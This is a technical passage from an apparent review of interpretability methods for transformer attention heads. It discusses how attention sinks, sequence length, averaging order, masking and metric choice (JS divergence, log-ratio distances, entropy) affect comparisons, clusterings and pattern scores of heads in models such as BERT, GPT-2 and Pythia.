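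A more basic disagreement is over whether a metric should be invariant to shared biases at all. Under this condition, a rise in a token's weight from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as a rise from 0.05 to about 0.35, if the ratios among the other tokens stay the same. A large enough shared bias on one token makes two heads attend almost entirely to it. If their value vectors for that token are similar, their outputs become nearly identical, but their Aitchison distance doesn't fall. The temperature condition can be challenged in a similar way, because how sharply a head attends is part of what it does. In the JS example, the attention of the head with (0.973, 0.027) is closer to (0.80, 0.20) than that of the evenly split head, at the temperature the model uses.

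The underlying question is whether attention is the kind of data Aitchison had in mind. Yamada and colleagues give the example of microbial counts, whose total depends on how deeply a laboratory sequences a sample and carries no information about the microbes. Attention weights, by contrast, multiply the value vectors, so their absolute size affects the output. The critique in *Analysis of composition on the original scale of measurement* doesn't discuss attention, but its general advice is relevant. It recommends building a statistical model for the application at hand, on the original scale, rather than transforming the data first.

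Papamichalis and Ruane reply that they study attention rows as objects of analysis and don't claim that models compute with log-ratios. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it makes the case for log-ratios depend on the question. Log-ratios suit the question in *Modelling Attention with Aitchison Geometry*, which is whether a model can still tell tokens apart when a longer input makes every weight smaller. They are less suitable for measuring how much two heads' outputs differ.

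### How much log-ratios add

Papamichalis and Ruane compared the content distance with JS on the content distributions in their ten models, using the averaged head signatures. Across all pairs of heads, the rank correlation between the two metrics ranged from 0.957 in GPT-2 to 0.998 in the image model. Agreement was weaker for nearest neighbours, which differed between the metrics for 13–27% of heads.

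The researchers also multiplied all the content scores by factors between 0.5 and 2, which is equivalent to changing a common temperature. This rescaling can't affect rankings by content distance. For content JS, it changed at most 6.6% of judgments about which of two heads was closer to a third. It had a larger effect on prune sets, the 20% of heads that a metric ranks as most redundant. It changed 38% of the prune set in Pythia-160M, about 30% in GPT-2 and Pythia-70M, and at most 13% in the other seven models.

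Keeping or dropping the sink changed 17–44% of JS judgments in the same models. Dropping the sink therefore matters more than the choice between JS and log-ratios, as Papamichalis and Ruane conclude. This evidence has the same limits as the reversal rates.

The definition of the sink can matter more than the choice of content metric. Dropping the first four tokens instead of only the first changed 1–21% of judgments by content JS and 1–18% by content distance. Papamichalis and Ruane write that the content distance was less sensitive in every model, but in the image model 1.2% of its judgments changed, compared with 1.0% for JS. An analyst who uses the content distance still has to specify which tokens count as the sink.

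### Tokens that receive almost no attention

The two metrics disagree partly because they weight tokens differently. For two similar content distributions, let $\Delta_i$ be the difference in the logarithm of token $i$'s weight and $\bar\Delta$ the average of these differences. Then

$$\mathrm{JS} \approx \tfrac{1}{8}\sum_i \pi_i\,\Delta_i^2, \qquad d_A^2 = \sum_i \big(\Delta_i-\bar\Delta\big)^2$$

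JS weights each token by the attention it receives, while the content distance weights all tokens equally. In a long row, many nearly unused tokens can therefore affect the content distance more than the few that the head relies on.

Suppose a head gives three content tokens 0.80, 0.10 and 0.04 of its content attention. Thirty more tokens receive 0.0015 each, and another thirty receive 0.0005 each. A second head swaps the weights of the two groups of thirty, which moves only 3% of the content attention. A third head swaps the weights of the top two tokens, which moves 70%. The content distance from the first head is 8.51 to the second and 2.94 to the third, so the second head is nearly three times as far away despite moving much less attention. The JS divergences are 0.008 and 0.310, in line with the amounts of attention moved.

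To check whether tiny weights distort their results, Papamichalis and Ruane measured how much of the squared content distance came from pairs of weights in which the smaller was below one millionth. These pairs contributed 4.6% in GPT-2 and at most 0.7% in the other models. They explain that these very small values tend to be similar across heads, so the differences nearly cancel.

This rules out distortion by extremely small weights, but the threshold is too low to answer the objection fully. Every weight in the example above is at least 0.0005, so the same check would give a share of zero. Repeating it with a threshold of 0.001 or 0.01 would be more informative. The high correlation with JS is better evidence that such extreme cases are rare, at least among averaged signatures. They may be more common in individual rows, because averaging evens out the smallest weights.

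Weights of exactly zero are also a problem because they have no logarithm. *An Explicit Link between Extreme Value Theory and Compositional Data Analysis* (2026) lists strictly positive parts as a requirement of the method, so masked tokens need separate treatment.

### Content dispersion and entropy

Log-ratios also give a measure for single rows, content dispersion, which is the Aitchison distance between a content distribution and a uniform one, or $\lVert\mathrm{clr}(\pi)\rVert$. It is 0 when a head spreads its content attention evenly and 0.980 for (0.80, 0.20). Like content entropy, it doesn't depend on sink mass, but it rises rather than falls as content attention becomes less even.

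Entropy and dispersion can give different answers about which head is more focused. Papamichalis and Ruane give the example of (0.800, 0.199, 0.001) and (0.780, 0.219, 0.001). The first has lower entropy (0.507 against 0.533 nats), which suggests it is more focused, but it also has lower dispersion (4.988 against 5.000), which suggests it is less focused.

Those values are close, but the disagreement can be much larger. A head that splits its attention (0.5, 0.4999, 0.0001) has a dispersion of 6.95, and one that splits it (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) has a dispersion of 2.36. The first dispersion is higher because one token receives almost nothing. But the second head is more focused, and its entropy is lower (0.394 nats, compared with 0.694). Papamichalis and Ruane accept that dispersion is no substitute for entropy, and content entropy is the better choice for claims about focus. A shared bias can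 also change dispersion, so dispersion lacks one of the main advantages of the content distance.

### Stability is not validity

Papamichalis and Ruane report that rankings by content distance never reversed when they switched between keeping and dropping the sink. The content distance ignores the sink by definition, so the rankings could not have reversed, and they describe the result as a check on their code. Content JS would also produce no reversals if the analyst always dropped the sink, as would a metric that gave every pair of heads a distance of 1.

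A reversal rate of zero can't show that the content distance measures the right thing. The distance may be stable because it leaves out something important, such as how much a head contributes to the output. Testing this requires evidence from outside the attention rows, such as how an ablation changes the model's predictions. In the pruning tests, neither content JS nor the content distance did best in every model, and in several models keeping the sink worked better than either.

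## Sequence length, averaging and other conditions of a fair comparison

Two analysts who drop the same sink and apply the same formula to the same head can still get different numbers if one uses longer texts, averages at a different stage of the calculation, or fills in masked tokens. These choices affect content entropy and content distance as well as the full-row metrics, and several of them can reverse the result of a comparison.

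### Entropy in rows of different lengths

A head that spreads its attention evenly over four tokens has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.386 nats, whether it can attend to 64 tokens or 1,024. Researchers often divide entropy by its maximum, $\ln n$, to put rows of different lengths on one scale. The result, normalised entropy, is 0.33 for this head at 64 tokens and 0.20 at 1,024, although it attends to four tokens in both cases.

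Raw entropy is suited to measuring how many tokens a head attends to, and normalised entropy to measuring how close a row is to uniform. The two measures can rank the same pair of rows in opposite orders. For example, a row that spreads attention evenly over 6 of 1,024 tokens has a raw entropy of 1.792 nats and a normalised entropy of 0.26. A row that spreads it evenly over 4 of 64 tokens has lower raw entropy (1.386 nats) but higher normalised entropy (0.33).

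Normalised entropy varies with sequence length, even as a measure of uniformity. A head that attends evenly to half of the available tokens scores 0.83 at 64 tokens and 0.90 at 1,024. The shortfall from maximum entropy, $\ln n - H$, is ln 2 at both lengths, so it is a better measure of the fraction of available tokens a head uses. It equals the KL divergence from the attention row to a uniform distribution.

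The same normalised entropy can correspond to different spreads of attention when the rows differ in length. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures how heads attend between blocks of table columns in TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. One head in layer 6 has a normalised entropy of 0.21 on both datasets. By the paper's formula for the number of blocks, the attention rows have 4 entries on one dataset and 35 on the other. If the entropy was normalised in the usual way, by dividing by $\ln n$ for a row of $n$ entries, the head's attention is equivalent to 1.3 evenly weighted blocks on the first dataset and 2.1 on the second. Comparisons between heads on the same dataset are unaffected, because all the heads attend over the same number of blocks.

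After dropping the sink, the analyst should divide the entropy by the logarithm of the number of content tokens. The content entropy of $p$, 0.500 nats, is 72% of the maximum for two tokens but 46% of the maximum for three, the count with the sink included. The difference is negligible in long rows.

In a decoder model, rows also differ in length within a single text. If a head always spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens available to it, its average entropy over the first 64 queries is 3.21 nats. Dividing that average by ln 64 gives 0.77, which makes the head look mildly selective. Dividing each row's entropy by its own maximum before averaging gives the correct value, 1. The analyst has to leave out the first row because its maximum is zero, and also the second row if the first token is dropped.

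Length can change the sink mass too. Suppose the exponentiated score of the sink is 45 times that of every other token. The sink then receives 42% of the attention in a 64-token row and 4% in a 1,024-token row, with no change in any score. Trained models may offset some of this dilution, but rescaling the entropy afterwards cannot undo it.

Comparing models with different tokenisers raises a similar problem. If one tokeniser splits every word into two tokens and another keeps words whole, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the same words has 0.69 nats more raw entropy in the first model. Distances between the two models' attention rows are undefined unless the analyst first sums the attention over each word's tokens.

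The simplest solution is to keep the length fixed. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, trained small image models on three datasets with images of two sizes. They cut the smaller images into patches of 4 by 4 pixels and the larger ones into 8 by 8, so every image has 64 patches. Raw and normalised entropy therefore rank their heads identically. They also removed the CLS token, because it has no position in the image, and rescaled the remaining attention weights. On all three datasets, their newer training recipe made attention in the early layers more concentrated, which a sink on CLS can't explain.

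A sink on an image patch could still lower the entropy, but their second metric helps rule this out. It measures the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. With the newer recipe, the lowest value for any head on one dataset was 0.008. If all patches attended to one sink patch, the average distance would be about 0.3 or more, so in this head each patch must attend almost entirely to itself or its closest neighbours.

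### Four entropy variants in one study

Fixing the length is harder when a model writes its own text. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, which concerns reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning, analyses responses of up to 8,192 tokens, so the last tokens can attend to far more text than the first. It ranks the tokens within each response by normalised entropy and compares the lowest 20% with the highest 20%. This removes differences between responses, but later tokens in a response still have more text visible to them. A token that attends evenly to 20 others has a normalised entropy of 0.57 when 200 tokens are visible and 0.33 when 8,000 are.

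The paper repeats its analysis with other definitions of entropy, reselecting the two groups each time. It measures how many positions a token needs to accumulate a given share of its attention, and how far back the token attends.

| Entropy used to form the groups | Group that needs fewer positions | Group that attends farther back |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised | Low entropy | Low entropy, slightly |
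| Raw | Low entropy | High entropy, by a wide margin |
| Raw, first 512 response tokens only | Low entropy | High entropy, by a smaller margin |
| Raw, largest 256 weights only | Low entropy | Little difference |

The agreement in the second column is weak evidence of robustness, because entropy measures how concentrated a row is, so low-entropy rows need fewer positions almost by definition. The reversal in the third column is more informative. Raw entropy can reach higher values late in a response, so late tokens tend to enter the high-entropy group. Dividing by $\ln n$ gives later tokens lower scores for the same spread of attention, so they tend to enter the low-entropy group. Late tokens have more distant text to attend to, so whichever group contains more of them will appear to attend farther back. The much smaller gap in the first 512 tokens supports this explanation. *Not All Tokens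 Learn Alike* attributes part of the raw-entropy result to length and concludes that attention entropy shouldn't be treated as a measure of distance.

Keeping only the largest $k$ weights gives all long rows the same maximum entropy, $\ln k$, but discards different amounts of attention from different rows. The paper's fixed-position variant keeps only the first 256 positions, which makes the rows equally long and their entropies comparable across the response. But for a token thousands of positions into the response, it measures only attention to the question and perhaps the opening of the answer. It leaves out all the recent reasoning, so the entropy may be irrelevant to what the model is computing at that token.

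### Log-ratio measures and length

Content dispersion, the log-ratio measure of how uneven a row is, grows with length even when the unevenness stays the same. If half of $n$ content tokens receive twice the weight of the others, their centred log-ratios are all plus or minus half of ln 2, so

$$\lVert\mathrm{clr}(\pi)\rVert = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{2}\,\ln 2$$

The dispersion is 2.8 at 64 tokens and 11.1 at 1,024. The rows are close to uniform at both lengths, with normalised entropies of 0.986 and 0.992, but the dispersion makes the longer row look four times as uneven. The content distance grows in the same way, because it sums squared differences over all tokens.

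Dividing by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens, gives 0.35 at both lengths but loses a useful property. Without the division, dropping a token can never increase an Aitchison distance. For $p$ and $r$ in the running example, the undivided distance is 1.961 with or without the sink. The divided distance is 1.13 with the sink and 1.39 without it, so dropping the sink makes the heads look further apart.

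Papamichalis and Ruane don't adjust their distances for the number of tokens. All their language-model rows have 63 content tokens, so distances within and between those models are on the same scale. Their image model has 196 content tokens, which by itself would make its distances about 1.8 times as large for the same typical log-ratio difference. Their reversal rates use only the order of distances within a model, so this difference in scale doesn't affect them.

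### Averaging rows before or after computing the metric

The entropy of an averaged row is never lower than the average of the row entropies, and it can be much higher. In a previous-token head, for example, each token puts all its attention on the one before it, so every row has zero entropy. Averaged over queries 2 to 65, the attention is spread equally over tokens 1 to 64, and the entropy of the averaged row is 4.16 nats, close to the maximum of 4.17 for 65 tokens. Averaging before computing entropy would therefore make this sharply focused head look almost completely diffuse.

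The gap between the two results measures how much the rows differ. It is zero for a head that attends to the same token from every position, and 4.16 nats for the previous-token head. Reporting both results distinguishes a head that attends to many tokens at once from one that attends to a different token from each position.

The result also depends on whether rows are averaged by position in the text or by distance from the query. When they are averaged by distance, the previous-token head keeps an entropy of zero because it always attends one place back. But a head that always attends to the first token appears to spread its attention evenly over distances from 1 to 64, with an entropy of 4.16 nats. Averaging by distance therefore preserves heads that track relative position and blurs sinks, while averaging by position does the reverse.

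The same issue arises when researchers average across heads. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* averages all the heads in a layer before computing entropy, as Sakai and colleagues do when choosing a layer for decoding. Suppose 32 heads each put 80% of their attention on the sink and 20% on a different content token. Each head has an entropy of 0.50 nats, but their average has an entropy of 1.19 nats. High entropy in an averaged row could therefore mean that individual heads attend broadly or that sharply focused heads attend to different tokens. Either way, the layer as a whole draws on many positions, so the paper's interpretation of high-entropy tokens as gathering diffuse context may be correct for the layer, but it doesn't follow for any single head. Santiago Toledo and Martínez keep heads separate and average only after computing entropy, as do Gupta and colleagues.

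Concatenating all of a head's rows into one vector before taking a cosine is another form of averaging, and it gives the rows very unequal weights. The squared length of a uniform row over $n$ tokens is $1/n$, so short rows and sharply focused rows dominate. For a uniform head in a 64-token text, the first four rows make up 44% of the vector's squared length. The first row is a single weight of 1 in every head, which raises all the cosines. Computing a cosine for each row and averaging the results gives every query the same influence.

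### Arithmetic and geometric means

An analyst who does need a single head signature has to choose a type of mean. An arithmetic mean adds up the weights that a token receives and divides by the number of rows. A geometric mean averages their logarithms, takes the exponential and rescales the result to sum to one. Consider three rows with the sink first:

$$(0.10,\ 0.88,\ 0.01,\ 0.01),\quad (0.10,\ 0.01,\ 0.88,\ 0.01),\quad (0.10,\ 0.01,\ 0.01,\ 0.88)$$

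The arithmetic mean is (0.10, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30). The geometric mean is also 0.10 for the sink, but only 0.044 for each content token, because two of that token's three weights are 0.01. Rescaling the geometric means to sum to 1 gives a signature of (0.43, 0.19, 0.19, 0.19). The sink appears to be the head's main target, although its weight is no more than 0.10 in any row.

A geometric mean favours tokens whose weights are steady across rows. It raised the average sink mass in all ten models that Papamichalis and Ruane measured, which suggests that attention to the sink varied less than attention to individual content tokens. The proportional increase was largest in Pythia-70M, from 0.08 to 0.43. A geometric mean can also lower the sink mass. If a head gives the sink 0.90 for one query and 0.02 for another, and splits the rest evenly between two content tokens each time, the arithmetic mean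 of the sink mass is 0.46 and the geometric mean is 0.30.

The type of mean can change which model has the stronger sink. Pythia-1B has a higher average sink mass than Pythia-410M in individual rows (0.59 against 0.52) but a lower one in geometric signatures (0.70 against 0.74). The claim that sink mass grows steadily with size within the Pythia family is therefore true of the rows but not of the signatures that Papamichalis and Ruane used to compute distances.

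A clear advantage of the geometric mean over the arithmetic mean is that it gives the same content distribution whether the analyst drops the sink before or after averaging. For example, the rows (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.10, 0.18, 0.72) have content distributions (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). With the arithmetic mean, dropping the sink first gives (0.50, 0.50), but averaging first gives (0.26, 0.74) because the second row contributes nine times as much content attention. The geometric mean gives (0.50, 0.50) in either order.

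Averaging first is appropriate for finding where most of a head's content attention goes, and dropping first for when every query should count equally. For sink mass, the arithmetic mean is better because it is the share of attention that the sink received.

### Masks and zeros

A causal mask gives each query a different support, the set of tokens over which rows are compared. Giving hidden tokens a weight of zero can make KL divergence infinite and leaves log-ratios undefined. Geometric means also fail, because a zero in one row makes a token's mean zero.

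Suppose a head always attends evenly to every token the mask allows. Its 32nd row has 32 weights of 1/32, and its 64th has 64 weights of 1/64. On the 32 tokens available to both queries, the two rows are identical after rescaling, so every distance between them is zero. If the analyst instead keeps all 64 tokens and fills the shorter row with zeros, the JS divergence is still finite, but the mask alone raises it to 0.216 nats, almost a third of its maximum.

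Replacing the zeros with a small value makes log-ratios computable, but the result then depends on that value. The usual method, multiplicative replacement, replaces each zero with $\varepsilon$ and shrinks the other weights slightly so that the row still sums to one. For these two rows, the Aitchison distance should be zero, but it is 32 if $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-5}$, 41 if it is $10^{-6}$ and 51 if it is $10^{-7}$.

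Papamichalis and Ruane avoid the problem by keeping only the first 64 tokens and using only queries that can attend to all of them. They report identical reversal rates for all three values of $\varepsilon$, but explain that their rows contained no zeros to replace, so this isn't evidence that replacement is harmless.

A fixed window is often unnecessary for comparing two heads of the same model, because heads with the same mask can attend to the same tokens at a given query position. One can compute the distance between the two heads' rows at each position and then combine the distances, as Clark and colleagues did with JS. This method keeps the recent tokens that a window at the start of the text leaves out. However, it doesn't give a single signature for each head, and it still requires a common support when the model restricts some layers to a local window, as GPT-OSS does.

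Zeros can also appear without a mask, because a model running in 16-bit precision rounds very small weights to zero. Papamichalis and Ruane found no such zeros in their window when they ran Llama 3.2 1B in 16-bit precision and GPT-2 in 32-bit. But rows with thousands of tokens are more likely to contain them, which is another reason to compute log-ratios from the scores.

Entropy is much less sensitive to zeros than log-ratio distances are, because a token with no weight contributes nothing. Santiago Toledo and Martínez add $10^{-12}$ inside the logarithm to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and this has no visible effect. Filling 1,000 masked places with $10^{-6}$ would add only about 0.014 nats. Reporting $\varepsilon$ is therefore essential for log-ratio distances but matters little for entropy.

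### Which tokens count as the sink

To remove the sink, researchers drop either the first token or the first four. How much this choice matters depends on the model. In Llama 3.2 3B, Papamichalis and Ruane found that switching between the two changed which of two heads was closer to a third in 20.5% of comparisons by content JS and 17.6% by content distance. In GPT-2, the figures were 6.4% and 3.9%, and in the image model about 1%.

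The choice of which tokens to drop matters more when the first token is a strong sink, because rescaling turns small remaining weights into large shares. Suppose a row gives 0.90 to the first token, 0.04 to the second, 0.01 each to the third and fourth, and 0.002 to each of 20 others. Dropping only the first token leaves the second with 40% of the content attention and a content entropy of 2.39 nats. Dropping the first four leaves a uniform distribution over 20 tokens, with an entropy of 3.00 nats.

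Dropping more tokens can never increase the content distance, and Papamichalis and Ruane found no violations in any pair of heads. No such rule holds for JS. Rankings by content distance can still change, because some distances shrink more than others.

Dropping four tokens is risky in short prompts, where the second, third and fourth may include the subject of the sentence. It is safer to measure how much attention each position receives across many texts, fix the list of tokens to drop before comparing any heads, then repeat the comparison with the other common list. If two heads have sinks on different tokens, the analyst has to drop both tokens from both rows so that the rows have the same support.

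The support can also determine which sinks can be dropped. In one analysis of BERT, Papamichalis and Ruane kept the first 64 tokens of 128-token passages, which excludes the closing SEP, and treated CLS as the only sink. When they used all 128 tokens, they dropped both CLS and SEP.

### Settings to report

| Setting | What a paper should state |
|---|---|
| Sink | Whether it is kept or dropped, which tokens it includes, how they were chosen, and the average sink mass |
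| Rescaling | Whether the remaining weights were rescaled to sum to one, and how any gate or learned sink term was treated |
| Texts and queries | The source and length of the texts, the tokeniser, and which query positions were used |
| Support | Which tokens the rows cover, and what share of the original attention they hold |
| Metric | The formula, the base of the logarithm, and whether JS is the divergence or its square root |
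| Length normalisation | Whether there is any, and whether it was applied to each row or to an average |
| Averaging | The order of averaging over queries, texts, heads and layers, the type of mean, and whether the metric came before or after |
| Zeros | The replacement value, how many weights it replaced, and the numerical precision |

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* nearly meets this standard for entropy. A table in its appendix lists the layer, the averaging over heads, the normalisation and the variants, but has no entry for the sink.

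For a single metric, all of this can fit into a few lines, as in this example: "We report content entropy in nats, without length normalisation, for queries 65 to 128 of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. We dropped the first token, which held 68% of attention on average, and rescaled the weights on all other visible tokens. For each head, we computed the entropy of each row in 32-bit precision, without replacing zeros, and took the arithmetic mean over queries and then over passages."

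## Sorting heads into types

A model can have hundreds of heads, so researchers often sort them into types instead of comparing them pair by pair. Some researchers cluster heads with similar attention rows. Others score each head for a named pattern, such as attending to the previous token. Sinks affect both methods. Clustering the three heads of the running example into two groups by cosine, JS or Euclidean distance puts $p$ with $r$ if the sink is kept, and with $q$ if it is dropped.

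### Clustering BERT's heads

Clark and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of heads by summing their JS divergences over tokens. (Their released code, *attention analysis*, averages the divergences instead, which changes only the scale.) They then used multidimensional scaling to place the heads on a two-dimensional map whose distances match the measured ones as closely as possible. On the map they saw several clear clusters, which often matched behaviours they had already found by other means.

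Heads in the same layer also tended to lie close together. This surprised Clark and colleagues, because earlier work had improved translation models by encouraging heads to differ. They suggested that dropout, which sets random attention weights to zero during training, might make heads redundant. Sinks could be a simpler explanation for part of the closeness. The main sinks in BERT change with depth, and in the deepest layers they are periods and commas. Two heads in the same layer therefore tend to share a sink, which lowers the divergence between their rows even if the rest of their attention differs.

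Papamichalis and Ruane clustered BERT's heads again, once with the sink tokens (CLS and SEP) and once without them. They used 512 Wikipedia passages of exactly 128 tokens, each starting with CLS and ending with a single SEP, and kept the complete attention rows. Of the 144 heads, 68 gave most of their attention to SEP and 12 gave most of it to CLS. They clustered with average linkage, which starts with each head in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance until the chosen number remains.

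They compared the two clusterings with the adjusted Rand index, which counts pairs of heads. Suppose there are $N$ pairs in all, and that the first clustering puts $a$ of them together, the second puts $b$ together, and both put the same $c$ together. Random clusterings with the same cluster sizes would share $ab/N$ pairs on average, so the index is

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{c - ab/N}{\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b) - ab/N}$$

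The adjusted Rand index is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For example, one clustering might split six heads into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another into {1, 2, 4} and {3, 5, 6}. They agree on whether to group 7 of the 15 pairs of heads together, but the index is −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

Papamichalis and Ruane also looked for the cluster that best matched the 68 SEP heads. They measured the match by Jaccard overlap, the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one.

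| Number of clusters | Adjusted Rand index, sinks kept against dropped | SEP overlap, sinks kept | SEP overlap, sinks dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.48 |

With the sinks kept, one cluster matches the group of SEP heads almost exactly. Their overlap is 0.92, as it would be if the cluster contained all 68 SEP heads and six others. With the sinks dropped, the overlap falls to about 0.48, and the two clusterings agree no more than chance would predict.

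Results for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B are similar, although those rows cover only the first 64 tokens. Averaged over 4, 6 and 8 clusters, the index for JS was 0.02 in GPT-2 and −0.08 in Llama. Cosine and Euclidean distance gave values between −0.09 and −0.01. Papamichalis and Ruane predicted that agreement would fall as sinks get stronger, but these values are too close to zero to test that.

Clustering also magnifies small differences between metrics. With the sink dropped for both, JS and the content distance order pairs of heads almost identically in Llama 3.2 1B (a rank correlation of 0.98), yet the index between their clusterings is only 0.33, and in GPT-2 it is 0.40. An index well below 1 therefore doesn't prove a serious disagreement. Values around zero are clearly worse, so here too the sink matters more than the metric.

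The overlap of 0.48 is consistent with two very different results. The SEP heads might have been merged with all the others, since a single cluster containing every head would score 68/144, or 0.47, and average linkage often produces one huge cluster and a few outliers. Or they might have split into two meaningful halves, since a cluster of 33 SEP heads and nothing else would score 0.49. The index can't be used to tell these cases apart either, because a clustering that puts all heads together scores exactly 0 against any other. Cluster sizes would resolve the question, but the table of results doesn't include them.

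### Is the SEP cluster an artifact?

The 68 heads in the SEP cluster give most of their attention to SEP, so the cluster is a true finding about sinks. Averaging the weights confirms this without a distance or a clustering method, and Clark and colleagues had reported heavy attention to SEP before they clustered anything. Papamichalis and Ruane overstate the point when they call the cluster an artifact of keeping the sink. Elsewhere in the preprint, they accurately describe it as "a property of the sink channel".

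A clustering of heads becomes misleading when a reader takes it as evidence that the heads in a group connect the same words. A head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs with 87% accuracy, and a head in layer 9 links prepositions to their objects with 76% accuracy. Both also attend to SEP, so a clustering dominated by SEP could easily put them in one group, although they track different grammatical relations.

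The sink-dropped clustering is no better a guide to content, because it compares averaged signatures, whereas Clark and colleagues compared heads token by token. An ordinary average makes a previous-token head and a head that always attends to the next token both look almost uniform. The JS divergence between these two heads is 0.693 nats, the maximum, for a typical query, but only about 0.005 nats between their averages.

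Averaged attention rows preserve attention to fixed positions and blur nearly everything else. In these passages CLS is always first and SEP always last, so mainly the two sinks survive the averaging, and removing them leaves little to cluster. Papamichalis and Ruane write that they used Clark and colleagues' own pipeline, but the averaging is a major departure from it. Average linkage is another departure, since the original paper describes only the map. Their result is good evidence that clusterings of averaged rows depend on the sinks, but it is still unknown whether the original clusters would disappear without them. Testing this would require dropping SEP and CLS from every row, summing the divergences token by token, and redrawing the map.

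### Scores for named patterns

Pattern scores avoid clustering by measuring how much attention a head gives to a target that the analyst defines in advance, such as the previous token. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared once and the text reaches "Mrs" again, the head attends to "Dalloway", the token that followed the earlier "Mrs". A retrieval head finds a relevant passage far back in a long text and copies from it.

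A sink lowers such a score in proportion. If the target receives a share $c$ of the attention on content, its share of the full row is

$$\text{raw score} = (1-s)\,c$$

Two heads with different sink masses can therefore change places:

| Head | Sink mass | Attention on induction target | Raw score | Content score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

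Head B has the higher raw score, but head A is far more selective about content. If the value vectors are similar, B moves two and a half times as much information from the target, so the raw score is useful for studying a head's output. The content score is better for studying what the head attends to apart from the sink. Like content entropy, it means little when the sink is very strong, since a head with 0.99 on the sink and 0.009 on the target also gets 0.90. Reporting the raw score and the sink mass together is best, because the content score for any single row can be calculated from them.

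Fixed thresholds make the problem worse. The blog post *Attention sink* counts a GPT-2 head as an induction head if its raw score is at least 0.4, so no head with a sink mass above 0.6 can pass, however selective it is. Some tests of retrieval heads count a success only when the target receives more attention than any other token, so a small change in sink mass can change the result. A head with 0.50 of its attention on the sink and 0.45 on the target fails, but it would pass with 0.40 on the sink and the same 0.45 on the target. Ignoring the sinks, as Clark and colleagues did in their grammatical tests, avoids this.

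Sinks can also raise a score slightly. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) scores heads on 64-token passages for four patterns, including local attention, which it defines as attention within a five-token window. The opening token lies inside that window for the first few queries, so a head that attends only to it would score about 0.08 for local attention.

Errors in defining the target token can matter more. The formula printed in *Attention sink* measures attention to the earlier copy of the current token instead of the token after that copy, so an analyst who used it would find duplicate-token heads rather than induction heads. The post's results are unaffected because its code is correct.

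### Heads that use the sink only on some inputs

So far we have described each head by a single sink mass, but many heads attend to the sink when the input lacks the pattern they respond to and to their target when the pattern is present. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) calls these states dormant and active. In a one-layer model trained on an artificial task, certain trigger tokens attended to the token before them, and all other tokens attended to the sink.

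Larger models behave the same way. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, ran GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Llama 3 8B on ordinary text and on a string of random tokens followed by an exact copy of itself. On ordinary text, three of GPT-2's induction heads gave between 0.79 and 0.97 of their attention to the first token. In the original random string there is nothing to continue, and the induction heads kept attending to the first token. During the copy, their attention to the induction targets reached 0.84–0.93. Previous-token heads gave their targets 0.99 of their attention and didn't change, because every token after the first has a previous token.

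*Attention sink* reports the same switch from a simpler test of GPT-2. It identified the induction heads with 25 random tokens, repeated once, then plotted their attention on ordinary text, which went overwhelmingly to the first token. The plot used a single text of 128 tokens, so it illustrates the switch more than it independently confirms it. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) extends the observation to a more abstract skill, adding numbers when every worked example in the prompt is off by one. Many of the heads involved attend to the first token, mostly at positions that don't affect the answer.

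The choice of test text can determine how a head is classified. Suppose an induction head gives 0.90 of its attention to its target when there is one and 0.90 to the sink otherwise, and one query in twenty has a target. Averaged over all queries, the target receives 0.045 and the sink about 0.86, so the head looks like a pure sink head. Dropping the sink doesn't help, because the other nineteen queries have no target. Averages over ordinary text favour patterns that are always available, such as attention to the previous token, over patterns that the text rarely triggers.

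*Through the Bottleneck* classified the 192 heads of a small model that stores keys and values in compressed form, and found five induction heads, all in layer 12. The proposed explanation is that the compression forces induction heads into one layer. But the test used 50 short children's stories, in which a word such as "the" often recurs with a different word after it. Induction heads in other layers may therefore have kept attending to the attention sink and been missed. Repeated sequences of random tokens would be a stronger test.

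Entropy can stay the same when a head switches from dormant to active. Suppose a dormant head puts 0.90 of its attention on the sink and 0.005 on each of 20 content tokens. When it becomes active, it puts 0.90 on one of those tokens and 0.005 on the sink and each of the other tokens. Both rows contain the same weights in a different order, so both have an entropy of 0.62 nats. Content entropy, which is computed over the content tokens alone after renormalizing their weights, falls from 3.00 to 0.60 nats.

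Li's analysis controlled for this. It used the Kreiss constant from matrix theory, which measures how much repeated use of the same attention matrix can temporarily amplify differences between tokens. In GPT-2's induction heads, the constant rose from 1.0–1.6 on ordinary text to 2.0–2.8 on repeated text. The rise was smaller when Li shuffled the weights within each row, which leaves row entropy unchanged, so repeated text changes where these heads attend, not only how concentrated their attention is. Across all heads, the change in the constant correlated moderately with induction score in GPT-2 (0.43) and Pythia (0.44), and weakly in Llama (0.18).

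An experiment by Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, helps explain why induction heads use the sink. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of random tokens. Near the end of each sequence, a symbol pointed back to an earlier token, and the model had to predict the token that had come right after that one. The tokens before this point were unpredictable. They counted a second-layer head as a sink head if it gave the first token more than 90% of its attention at the unpredictable positions, and they discarded models that solved the task less than 95% of the time.

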